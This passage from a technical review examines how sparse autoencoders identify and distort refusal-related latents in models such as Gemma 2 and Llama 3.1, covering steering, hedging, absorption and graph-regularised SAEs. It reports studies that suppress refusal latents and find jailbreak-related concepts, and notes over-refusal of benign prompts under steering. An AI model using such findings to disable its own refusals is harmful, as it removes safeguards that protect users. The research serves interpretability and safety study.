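SAEs can also help separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) looked for latents that causally affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They searched seven categories of harm and found 7 latents in Gemma and 10 in Llama that recurred in all of them. Intervening on these shared latents changed refusal much more than intervening on category-specific ones, which had little effect by themselves in Llama.

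They suggest that the specific latents represent kinds of harm, such as violence or drugs, and feed into common latents for refusal. In support, they found that intervening on harm latents suppressed about half of the refusal latents, while intervening on a random set suppressed 5 per cent in Gemma and 19 per cent in Llama. Intervening on harm latents also reduced the probability that the model's reply would open with "I", as refusals typically do, much more than intervening on random latents did.

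The size of the common set is easier to interpret here than in the lists of 1,000, because Yeo and colleagues started from far fewer latents and tested their effects. But they chose those latents for their similarity to a difference-in-means refusal direction. This makes a shared refusal mechanism easier to find and could exclude latents that contribute to refusal along another direction.

Joad and colleagues' study of activations in Gemma 2 9B also suggests that refusals of harmful and benign prompts differ. They compared refused with answered prompts within each group, which held harmfulness constant. If refusal always shifted the activation in one direction, the two comparisons should have given nearly the same vector, but the average cosine similarity was only 0.28. The refused and answered prompts may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that the usual contrast between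 refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones may not measure refusal alone.

Latents also may not act independently. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) examined the same two models as Yeo and colleagues and found interactions between latents, and redundant latents that stay dormant until earlier ones are suppressed.

Suppose, for example, that either of two latents, A and B, is enough for refusal, but B becomes active only when A is absent. Ablating A alone has no visible effect because B then becomes active, and ablating B alone has none because B was already inactive. An experimenter who tested latents one at a time would conclude that neither contributes to refusal, and would have to ablate both together to see that they do.

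B would also be missing from a list based on firing rates on ordinary prompts, such as the ones Joad and colleagues used. If suppressing one latent activates others, any loss of capability might come from the first latent, the replacements or their interaction. None of this requires curved features, because A and B could each have a fixed direction while later layers respond to them nonlinearly.

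### Refusal latents and benchmark scores

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024), which amplified refusal latents to make models safer, had already found signs of a connection between these latents and capability. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers held each of two latents at increasingly high values. The model refused more unsafe prompts, but it also refused more safe ones and did worse on general benchmarks.

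This could be entanglement, with refusal and ability relying on the same latents, but there are other possible explanations. A refused mathematics question counts as wrong even if the model could have solved it. Holding a latent at a high value on every token can also push the activations into a region the model never normally reaches. SAE reconstruction loses some information even without steering, so O'Brien and colleagues also measured the model's performance with reconstruction alone.

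Their own comparison gives further reason for doubt. For the same improvement in refusal, one latent preserved benchmark scores better than the other, so at least part of the loss with the worse latent was not a necessary result of refusing more. Similarly, in the comparison between the two kinds of refusal direction on TruthfulQA, a better-chosen direction reduced the side effects.

Later work has mostly studied suppressing refusal rather than amplifying it. When Yeo and colleagues suppressed refusal latents, they found only minor losses in reasoning, except for Llama on the ARC science questions. Their results don't contradict the earlier finding, because amplifying refusal might harm a model's performance even if suppressing it does little damage. Joad and colleagues cite the 2024 study as evidence that steerable refusal latents exist, but they don't revisit the drop in benchmark scores.

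To find out whether refusals explain the drop, a researcher could compare the steered and unsteered models' accuracy on only the benchmark questions that the steered model tries to answer. Both models should be scored on the same questions because the steered model might refuse harder or easier questions more often. If their accuracy were the same, the steered model would have kept its ability but used it less often. Any remaining loss could come from an imprecise latent, so other ways of producing the same increase in refusal would also need testing.

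### How much variety the latents expressed

Reconstruction provides the most direct evidence that an SAE can represent the different refusal directions. For each prompt, Joad and colleagues summed the decoder directions of only the category's top refusal latents, weighted by the latents' activations, and compared the sum with the category's difference-in-means direction. The average cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.97 for all eleven categories.

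A single common direction couldn't have produced these results. The average cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed directions is 0.85 for incomplete requests and 0.97 for over-refusal, or angles of about 31 and 14 degrees. The two original directions are about 94 degrees apart. If both comparisons use the same layer, a typical reconstruction for one category must therefore be at least 48 degrees from a typical reconstruction for the other, with a cosine similarity of no more than 0.67. The SAE preserved a substantial part of the difference between the two directions, even if many of the same latents were involved.

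We would expect this from non-negative sums, since changing the weights on a few shared latents can produce many directions, as in a refusal cone. Latents in the tail can add whatever is specific to a category. The specific latents that Joad and colleagues labelled included ones for harassment, predictions of exact future events, and requests to draw pictures.

The similarities are less conclusive than they look. Joad and colleagues compared each reconstruction with its own category's direction, but the figures would be easier to interpret alongside the reconstruction's similarity to the other ten directions. The averages can also hide failures on individual prompts. The safety concerns set averaged 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so some of its prompts must have had much poorer reconstructions. A vector that points in nearly the right direction may also lack something the model needs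 to refuse, so the replacement test suggested earlier for refusal cones would be useful here too.

On this evidence, an SAE represented the differences between broad categories of refusal in Gemma well. Most of the apparent uniformity came from averaging the latents, steering at high strength and counting all refusals as the same. But the categories are separate groups of prompts, so their average directions don't show whether refusal varies continuously along a curve within a category, or whether an SAE would break such a curve into fragments.

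## How the sparsity constraint can create or hide entanglement

GPT-4 gave some refusal latents different labels in different datasets, which could mean that the SAE had merged features the model represents separately. Under some conditions, SAE training rewards such mergers even when every feature in the model is a single direction. Under others, it rewards splitting a single feature into latents that look like unrelated concepts.

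### One latent for two features

Suppose again that a model represents chemistry and harm by perpendicular directions $c$ and $g$, both of length one. Harm occurs only in chemistry text, on half of the chemistry tokens, so the activation on a chemistry token is either $c$ or $c+g$. An SAE without an offset has only one latent for both features. If its decoder direction $d$ has length one, the best activation is $d\cdot x$, and the average squared error on chemistry tokens is

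$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-(d\cdot x)\,d\rVert^2=1.5-d^\top M d,\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Here 1.5 is the average squared length of the activations, and $M$ contains the average products of their chemistry and harm components. The error is smallest when $d$ points along the leading eigenvector of $M$, which is $0.85c+0.53g$.

| Chemistry token | Error with a pure chemistry latent | Error with the best latent | Harm component in the best latent's reconstruction |
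|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Harmful | 1 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.19 | |

The mixed latent cuts the error by more than half, so training will favor it. In its reconstruction, harmless chemistry looks 62 per cent as harmful as dangerous chemistry. A readout along $g$ in the model would give exactly 0 for harmless chemistry and 1 for dangerous chemistry, so the mixture comes from the dictionary and not from the model.

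How much harm the latent takes on depends on the training text.

| Share of chemistry tokens that are harmful | Cosine similarity of the best latent with harm | Error with a pure chemistry latent | Error with the best latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 25% | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

In ordinary web text, the share is presumably well below 10 per cent, and the latent would stay close to pure chemistry. In a collection of prompts assembled to study harm, it could easily be half. Two researchers could therefore train SAEs on the same model and disagree about whether chemistry and harm are entangled. (Leaving out the offset makes little difference if chemistry is rare in the text as a whole, because the average activation is then close to zero.)

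*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) names this effect, in which a latent mixes features because the SAE has too few latents to give each its own. The paper reports training one-latent SAEs on two artificial features. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, in a fifth of the first's appearances, the latent's similarity to the second was about a quarter of its similarity to the first. The calculation above gives a ratio of 0.24 for this case.

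When the two features were independent, the latent contained only the first feature, but the SAE's offset included the second at a strength of 0.2, the rate at which it occurred. When the features occurred together less often than chance would predict, the latent included a negative component of the second. In the same way, a cooking latent could acquire a negative harm component because recipes are rarely dangerous. Steering with it would then also push the model away from harm, an effect unrelated to cooking.

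A stronger sparsity penalty prevented mixing when the features were only weakly correlated. It didn't help when one feature implied the other or when the two tended not to occur together, because mixing in those cases doesn't make the latent fire more often. The reconstruction term in the loss causes the mixing. Adding a second latent prevented it for features that were merely correlated.

To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs they had trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and continued training. For comparison, they trained copies without the extra latents on the same text. If an old latent's decoder direction had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, that direction should shift away from the new latent's direction. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank as the SAEs grew, but even at 65,536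 latents, the largest size tested, it was above the level expected from noise.

In one case, a single added latent came to represent links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction represented a more general kind of link. The experiment stopped at 65,536 latents and models of about 2 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether very large dictionaries still hedge.

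### Too few active latents

An SAE with a latent for every feature can still entangle features if it can't activate all the latents an input requires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this with five artificial features, each present 40 per cent of the time, so two were present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with each other.

An SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. A second SAE started from the correct solution, but with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for four of the features each took on part of the fifth. When the correlations were negative instead of positive, those latents took on negative components of the fifth feature. The four latents didn't mix with one another in either case.

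A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features together, and the latents for the most common features were the worst affected. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also learned mixtures, but many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. Researchers commonly choose between SAEs by reconstruction error, which here would lead them to reject the correct one.

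The damage could also persist. An SAE that began training with an L0 of 2 still had many incorrect latents after the researchers gradually raised the L0 to 11, whereas an SAE whose L0 started at 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary can't minimise the error when L0 is too low. According to the proof, two features will mix whenever both are present and the SAE can activate only one of their latents, even if the features are uncorrelated. But uncorrelated features did not mix in the five-feature test, probably because the proof leaves out the offset. As the hedging experiments showed, an offset can account for a feature's average presence, and only departures from that average cause a latent to mix features. This would also explain why negative correlations produced negative mixing, which the proof's formula does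 not predict.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso needed an indirect check. If many latents contain a piece of the same common feature, their decoder directions will be more alike. They therefore averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of the $h$ latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{2}{h(h-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|.$$

In the artificial tests, this average was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also did best at roughly that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Since the average and the benchmark measure different things, their agreement is good evidence that setting L0 very low damages SAEs.

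The evidence for a specific correct L0 is weaker. For layer 5 of Gemma, the curve had a long, nearly flat bottom, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly too low. At an L0 of 750, the distribution of projections onto the latents suggested that it was too high for some latents and too low for others, so there may be no single correct L0.

The check also can't rule out entanglement in an individual latent, because a single latent that mixed chemistry with harm would barely change an average over so many pairs.

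Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use have too low an L0. They estimate that layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B needs 200 to 250 active latents, whereas most of the public SAEs they surveyed have fewer than 100. The comparison is rough because the survey covers SAEs of different sizes from different models and layers, and their experiments show that smaller dictionaries need a lower L0. If the conclusion is broadly right, many researchers who look for refusal latents in ready-made SAEs are using dictionaries that mix correlated features. Steering with such a latent would change several features at once, which could contribute to the lower benchmark scores that O'Brien and colleagues saw when they amplified refusal latents.

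A correct L0 may not be enough for an SAE to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 features, using settings that matched the data. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three features, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did almost as badly. In a second test, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, and the paper attributes the low recovery to the influence of the most frequent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had recovered all of their 50 features with BatchTopK, so designs that succeed on small artificial problems may fail on larger ones.

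All the artificial features in these experiments were linear, so a latent that mixes safety with capability is no evidence that the model represents either in a curved or multidimensional form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also note that SAEs can fail even when every feature is linear.

### A second latent that hides the first

The worked example in their proof is almost the same as the chemistry example. The first feature is present alone 40 per cent of the time, both features are present 40 per cent of the time, and neither is present otherwise. The SAE has two latents and can activate only one at a time. The proof fixes the second latent at the second feature, and changing the first latent from the first feature alone to a mixture of the two lowers the error from 0.4 to about 0.15.

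If the second latent can change too, the SAE can do better still. Let one latent have the decoder direction $c$ and the other $(c+g)/\sqrt2$. The first fires only on harmless chemistry and the second only on harmful chemistry, and together they reconstruct every token perfectly with one latent active at a time. A ReLU encoder can do this with the readouts

$$a_1=\mathrm{ReLU}\big((c-g)\cdot x\big),\qquad a_2=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sqrt2\,g\cdot x\big).$$

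The two latents' activations are 1 and 0 on harmless chemistry, and 0 and $\sqrt2$ on harmful chemistry. An SAE with two pure latents would need both for harmful chemistry, so a sparsity penalty favours the first arrangement even when L0 isn't fixed.

An analyst would get contradictory answers about the two features, depending on the test.

| Test | Result | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| See when the latents fire | Never together | Chemistry and harm are separate |
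| Compare the decoder directions | Cosine similarity of 0.71 | They are related |
| Switch off the chemistry latent on harmful chemistry | Nothing changes, because it was already off | Refusal doesn't depend on chemistry |
| Switch off the harm latent on harmful chemistry | Both components disappear | Refusal and chemistry depend on each other |

The third test is the most worrying for anyone trying to rule out model entanglement. Suppose the model does use its chemistry feature to decide whether to refuse. Switching off the latent labelled "chemistry" would leave refusal intact, because on dangerous requests the other latent supplies the chemistry direction in the reconstruction. The analyst would wrongly report that refusal doesn't need chemistry.

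Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the direction of the general one. They reproduced it with four artificial features. The SAE learned all four when they were independent, but when one could occur only alongside another, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

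Their main example from a language model concerns spelling. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on most tokens that start with S but fails on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a linear classifier for initial S, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes roughly as much of that direction. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers removed the classifier's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect, so the model was using the absorbed part.

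They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. Their measure counts only cases where the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent clearly dominates, so it probably misses many. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed direction. Dalili and Mahdavi apply it to families of concepts in GPT-2 as well as to first letters.

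Absorption may occur even when neither concept contains the other. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined the latents that fire in place of first-letter latents. None represented a concept contained in the first-letter concept, and 99.99 per cent represented one that only partly overlapped with it. In one SAE, for example, a latent for "st" took over some of the tokens starting with S. Absorption was also spread across many latents, each covering only about 1 per cent of the tokens that the main latent missed.

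If this holds more generally, absorption is more relevant to safety, because chemistry and harm overlap without either containing the other. A latent for harmful requests could have many small gaps, each covered by a latent for a topic such as explosives or fraud. An analyst who looked only at the examples that activate the harm latent most would miss these gaps.

### Perpendicular pieces of one circle

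Researchers often treat a cosine similarity near zero as a sign that two latents represent unrelated concepts. That inference fails for a multidimensional feature. If an SAE tiles a circle with sixteen evenly spaced latents, each latent has two others exactly a quarter-turn away, and

$$d_0\cdot d_{90}=\cos 90^\circ=0.$$

If only one latent is active at a time, the two latents also never fire together. They are parts of one irreducible feature, and neither has meaning without the other latents on the circle, even though the two look unrelated by both standards.

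With four latents and two active at once, the latents at 0 and 90 degrees fire together in the quarter of the circle between them. Their activations there are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$, so plotting one against the other traces an arc, whereas independent features would fill an area.

An ablation experiment can lead to the same mistake. Removing the direction $d_0$ moves a point at angle $\theta$ from $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ to $(0,\sin\theta)$. The component along $d_{90}$ doesn't change, so an experimenter who checked only that component would find no side effects. But the points at 30 and 150 degrees are now identical, so a later layer that uses the position on the circle can no longer distinguish them. If the severity of a request and the user's apparent intent formed such a feature, a researcher could label one latent "severity" and the other "intent", confirm that their directions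 are perpendicular, and wrongly conclude that editing one would not affect the model's judgement of the other.

The problem gets worse for features with more dimensions. If latents point in random directions within a feature's subspace, the share of pairs with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.2 is 13 per cent in two dimensions, 30 per cent in five and 56 per cent in sixteen. More than half of the pairs within a sixteen-dimensional feature would therefore be mistaken for nearly perpendicular concepts.

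There is evidence from a real model that SAEs divide a single part of the residual stream among latents. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) studied dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. Many of them form pairs with opposite decoder directions, and each pair reconstructs one direction of the residual stream. When the researchers removed the subspace of these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, far fewer of them appeared, so dense latents reflect something in the model and are not just a product of SAE training. Opposite pairs are easy to find because their cosine similarity is near −1, but this test would not pick out related latents whose decoder directions are at right angles.

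The quarter-turn argument shows what could happen if refusal or harm had an irreducible form, but no study discussed here has established that either does. The argument does mean that low similarities between refusal latents and capability latents are not enough to show that the two sets of latents are independent.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE can also make two things look separate by omitting whatever connects them. If the model combines chemistry and harm in a component that the SAE fails to reconstruct, the remaining latents may separate the two cleanly. Experimenters often change latents and then add the reconstruction error back to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour, but this also restores the missing component unchanged.

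Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, made an early study of this error in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map $B$ that predicts the error from the original activation, and defined the nonlinear part as the share of the variance that the SAE and the map together fail to explain:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}}=1-R^2\big(x,\;\hat x+Bx\big).$$

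The map explained 15 to 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of the error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew at a fixed L0. In other layers, it seemed to fall somewhat, though there were few SAEs to compare. The nonlinear part also fell when L0 rose. A better method for choosing activations reduced the total error but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

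An SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59 per cent of the variance unexplained, against 54 per cent for one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to interpret. The nonlinear part is therefore unlikely to be just ordinary features not yet learned. Both parts affected the model's next-word predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part also contains information that the model uses.

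"Nonlinear" here means only that a linear map can't predict the error from the activation. A curved feature would produce such error. For a circle covered by eight latents with one active at a time, a linear map could predict only 5 per cent of the error. But a linear feature can produce nonlinear error too. If a latent activates only when the feature exceeds a threshold, the error equals the feature's intensity below the threshold and zero above it, which no straight line can fit.

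The results on dictionary size are also evidence against tiled circles as the main source of the nonlinear part. If larger dictionaries divided these circles more finely, each doubling in size should have cut the nonlinear part to about a quarter, but in the middle layers it barely changed.

Later work suggests that an SAE's training text affects the error it leaves. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma 2 9B SAEs trained on clinical text with general-purpose ones. The specialised SAEs left less error, but a larger share of it was nonlinear. The paper attributes this to the specialised SAEs learning many linear features of medical language that the general ones had missed. An SAE trained on harmful requests might likewise recover linear harm features that a general one misses, and still leave some error.

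According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike a model's training data activate more SAE latents and often leave a larger reconstruction error. Some attacks on chat models use strange wording or formats, so the SAE may be least reliable on the prompts that safety researchers most want to understand.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that SAEs shrink features that share dimensions with others and can drop them completely. In one of its examples, two features with values of 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.2 and 0. A third, weaker feature has a dimension to itself and keeps its value of 0.5, so it wrongly appears to be the strongest. If harm shared its dimensions with many topics but chemistry did not, an analyst could conclude that a dangerous request was mostly about chemistry.

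Figures from different papers on SAE error are hard to compare because, as Shi and colleagues point out in their September 2026 review, researchers use the term "dark matter" for several different measurements. The review also distinguishes structure that is poorly suited to a sparse dictionary from errors in fitting the dictionary. Only the first would be evidence about the shape of the model's own representations.

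### Which effect to expect

Whether an SAE creates entanglement or hides it depends on its size, its L0, its training text and the features themselves.

| Effect | What the features must be like | What makes it worse | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Correlated, or one implies the other | Fewer latents | A latent mixes separate features |
| Mixing from a low L0 | Correlated, with more present than the SAE can activate | Lower L0 | Many latents mix separate features |
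| Absorption | Overlapping, or one implies the other | More latents, lower L0 | A general latent is silent where its feature is present, and a specific latent mixes the two |
| Tiling | Multidimensional | Too few active latents, or a penalty on the sum of activations | Parts of one feature look unrelated |
| Unreconstructed features | Rare, weak or poorly suited to a sparse sum | Lower L0 | A connection between features is missing |

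A low L0 makes almost all of these effects worse, so raising L0 is a reasonable first step when it is clearly too low. Changing the number of latents is less straightforward, because adding latents reduces hedging but allows more absorption.

Matryoshka SAEs have small inner dictionaries, which reduce absorption but are prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In an artificial test with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, the right weight made the effects nearly cancel. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, an intermediate weight improved several measures of how well the latents separated concepts.

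No weight they tried worked perfectly when the specific features had different frequencies. With features present on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the general feature's appearances, the best compromise still mixed the most common one into the general latent and let the rarest one's latent absorb part of the general feature. If a general harm feature behaved the same way, its latent would partly represent the most common kind of harm and miss some cases of the rarest. General harm could then falsely appear entangled with the most common topic and separate from the rarest.

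The strength of the sparsity penalty can also decide whether related concepts share a latent. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, considers a parent concept, such as fruit, with $k$ of its specific children present at once. Giving each child its own latent costs $k\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. Using one shared direction costs only $\lambda$, but it loses whatever distinguishes the children. If the distinctive part of each child has size $\alpha$, the shared direction is cheaper when

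$$\lambda>\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}.$$

Zhang also calls this absorption, but here the parent replaces the children, the reverse of the "short" example. The threshold falls as more children appear together and as they become more alike. It is infinite when only one child is present, because merging saves nothing. Zhang tested a consequence of this rule on word families in SAEs for Pythia 160M. The gap between parent and child decoder directions followed the predicted order, with partial correlations of −0.68 and −0.93 at two layers, and the result held on families left out of the original analysis.

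The rule suggests that an SAE is most likely to merge kinds of harm that differ only slightly and often occur in the same request, such as threats and harassment. It is less likely to merge harm with an ordinary skill that the model represents along a very different direction. The rule does not cover the mixing caused by having too few latents, which can affect correlated features however different they are.

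For rare harms, an SAE trained on general web text probably has a greater risk of hiding entanglement than of creating it. Harmful text makes up such a small share of most topics that adding a harm component to the topic latents would barely reduce the reconstruction error, and a rare harm may never get a latent of its own. Creating entanglement is a greater risk for a small SAE trained on safety datasets, where harm and a few topics occur together far more often than in normal use. These predictions follow from the examples above, and only an experiment that varied the training text could confirm them.

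The direct demonstrations come mainly from artificial features and ordinary concepts (spelling, links in web pages and word families). They show that the mechanisms are real, but not how much those mechanisms affect refusal. The best-supported case of apparent entanglement for a safety behaviour is the TruthfulQA comparison, in which a better-chosen refusal direction caused less damage, but that comparison didn't involve an SAE.

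These mechanisms could produce results like those in *ConceptGuard* (2025), which trained an SAE to find concepts related to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Of the 134 latents it selected as rich in meaning, 131 fired strongly on prompts about illegal and dangerous activities, which the paper treats as a sign that the latents have several meanings.

Hedging could be responsible, because the SAE had only four times as many latents as its input had dimensions. But the category is broad, and the SAE was trained on the model's first block, where latents often respond to individual words. A latent for "money" or "computer" could fire strongly on many requests for help with crime without containing any harm component. Retraining the SAE with more latents and a higher L0 would help distinguish these explanations, since hedging should weaken, while a latent for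 an ordinary word should still fire on the same prompts.

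## Testing separability with subspaces and groups of latents

More latents or a higher L0 can repair a badly fitted SAE, but its output is still a sum of fixed directions. Bhalla and colleagues want dictionaries whose basic units are geometric shapes, and until those exist, they regard grouping latents after training as the best option. Several research groups have already begun to change the dictionary itself. If a new design describes refusal better than a standard SAE does, the improvement could be evidence about the geometry of refusal, or the new design could just yield better directions for steering.

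### Smoothing directions over co-active neurons

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, argue that standard SAEs split safety concepts into weakly related fragments. They start by measuring which coordinates of the model's activations, which they call neurons, rise and fall together across harmful and harmless prompts. Pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 become connected in a graph. Training then minimises

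$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda_s\sum_j a_j+\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}+\lambda_g\sum_j\sum_{u<v}A_{uv}\left(\frac{d_{ju}}{\sqrt{\deg_u}}-\frac{d_{jv}}{\sqrt{\deg_v}}\right)^2.$$

The first two terms are those of an ordinary SAE, and the third rewards latents that help a linear classifier recognise harmful prompts. The last term is new, and is large when a decoder direction gives very different weights to neurons that usually act together. In this term, $A_{uv}$ is the similarity of neurons $u$ and $v$ (zero if they aren't connected), $d_{ju}$ is the weight of neuron $u$ in the decoder direction of latent $j$, and $\deg_u$ is the total similarity of $u$ to its neighbours.

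The penalty applies to each decoder direction separately, so it doesn't group latents, and each latent still has a single fixed direction. The graph also depends on the coordinates, because rotating the residual stream along with the weights that read from it would change the graph but not the model's behaviour.

Yeon and colleagues tested the method on the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no safety training. They used a classifier on the SAE's latents to decide when to intervene, and steered the model using a bank of about 5,200 SAE decoder directions from four layers. The safety score in the table is the percentage of harmful JailbreakBench requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused. The other columns are scores for general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics.

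| Method | Safety score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | −8.2 | 74.6 | 69.7 | 79.4 |
| Standard SAE, with classifier | 58.8 | 70.2 | 66.7 | 75.9 |
| Graph-regularised SAE, with classifier | 78.9 | 70.4 | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Graph-regularised SAE, steering every token | 61.7 | 62.6 | 59.8 | 65.7 |

The graph penalty added 20.1 points to the safety score with almost no further drop in the other three scores. Yeon and colleagues attribute the gain to better steering directions. However, when the classifier is confident that a prompt is harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of steering the model's reply. Since the classifier takes the SAE's latents as input, the graph penalty might have improved harm detection, steering or both. Steering every token with a standard SAE would help separate these effects, but Yeon and colleagues don't report that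 test.

A comparison of graphs suggests that the structure matters. On validation data, the method scored 90.1 with the chosen graph, 60.1 with a random one and 53.6 with none. The baseline is uncertain, because a standard SAE with the same bank and classifier scored 72.5 in another comparison on validation data. But the penalty may mainly favour the directions in which activations vary most, because neurons that vary together tend to define those directions. Changing them has a large effect whatever the shape of refusal's representation.

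The case for several dimensions rests on another comparison. The full bank scored 90.1 on the validation data, while its single best direction scored 55.4. That sets one direction at one layer against thousands of directions at four layers. A fairer test would allow one direction per layer, at a matched strength. Nor is the number of directions in the bank a measure of dimension, since 1,000 near-copies of one direction still span little more than a line. In each layer, steering changes the activation by a multiple of

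$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\,d_i d_i^{\top}\Big)\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of direction $d_i$ and $\delta_i$ is its sign. The eigenvalues of the matrix in brackets would show how many dimensions the bank really changes.

Yeon and colleagues also projected safe and unsafe prompts onto the graph's axes and found that no single axis separated them. They call this consistent with a distributed, nonlinear representation, but it is equally consistent with a single harm direction that isn't aligned with any of the axes.

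The paper describes the graph as a useful assumption for steering and doesn't claim to have found how the model implements refusal. The results support the graph's usefulness for steering but provide little evidence about whether refusal has more than one dimension.

The last row of the table is more direct evidence about entanglement. Steering every token lowered the three capability scores by 11.9 points on average, compared with 4.2 when the classifier decided when to steer. The classifier avoids much of the drop by not steering on ordinary questions, but this doesn't make the directions any more separate from the model's skills. Some of the 11.9 points may come from refused questions, so the figure may overstate how much ability the model lost.

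### Choosing latents one after another

Costa and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, keep the ordinary decoder and change how the encoder chooses latents. A standard encoder computes all the activations at once. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the process on what remains:

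$$j_t=\arg\max_j\,d_j\cdot r_t,\qquad r_{t+1}=r_t-(d_{j_t}\cdot r_t)\,d_{j_t}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the part of the activation not yet explained at step $t$. After each step, this remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen.

Matching pursuit helps when related concepts have similar directions. Suppose a dictionary has latents for general harm, threats and harassment. The threat and harassment directions are both perpendicular to the harm direction and have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each other. If a prompt contains harm at strength 1 and threats at strength 0.8, a readout along the harassment direction gives 0.48, although the prompt contains no harassment. A standard encoder has to learn to cancel that overlap. Matching pursuit subtracts harm and then threats, leaving nothing for the harassment latent to reconstruct.

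Costa and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial features arranged as a tree, with 11 general features and nine specific ones, grouped in threes under three of the general features. Standard and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption, and a Matryoshka SAE introduced negative overlaps between related specific features. The matching pursuit SAE recovered the structure when related features overlapped slightly or moderately, but not when they overlapped strongly. On four image models, it explained more variance with the same number of active latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies the same design and reports that the SAE's reconstruction error keeps falling as it selects more latents, which other SAEs don't guarantee.

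The method could suit safety concepts that form a hierarchy, but its tree consists of linear features, and better reconstruction of images is not evidence about how many dimensions refusal has. Costa and colleagues present the method as a way to study one kind of structure and don't claim it is a better SAE in general.

Matching pursuit can also make single latents harder to interpret. For a point 10 degrees from the nearest of the circle's sixteen evenly spaced latents, the first step gives that latent an activation of 0.98 and leaves a remainder of length 0.17 at a right angle to it. Another latent points exactly along the remainder, so the second step completes the reconstruction. This second latent represents a small correction here but marks its own segment for points elsewhere on the circle, so its meaning depends on which latent came before it.

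### Groups of directions and quadratic latents

Group-sparse dictionaries penalise the number of active groups rather than the number of active latents. A common penalty adds up the length of each group's activations,

$$\sum_{\text{groups } G}\sqrt{\sum_{j\in G}a_j^2}.$$

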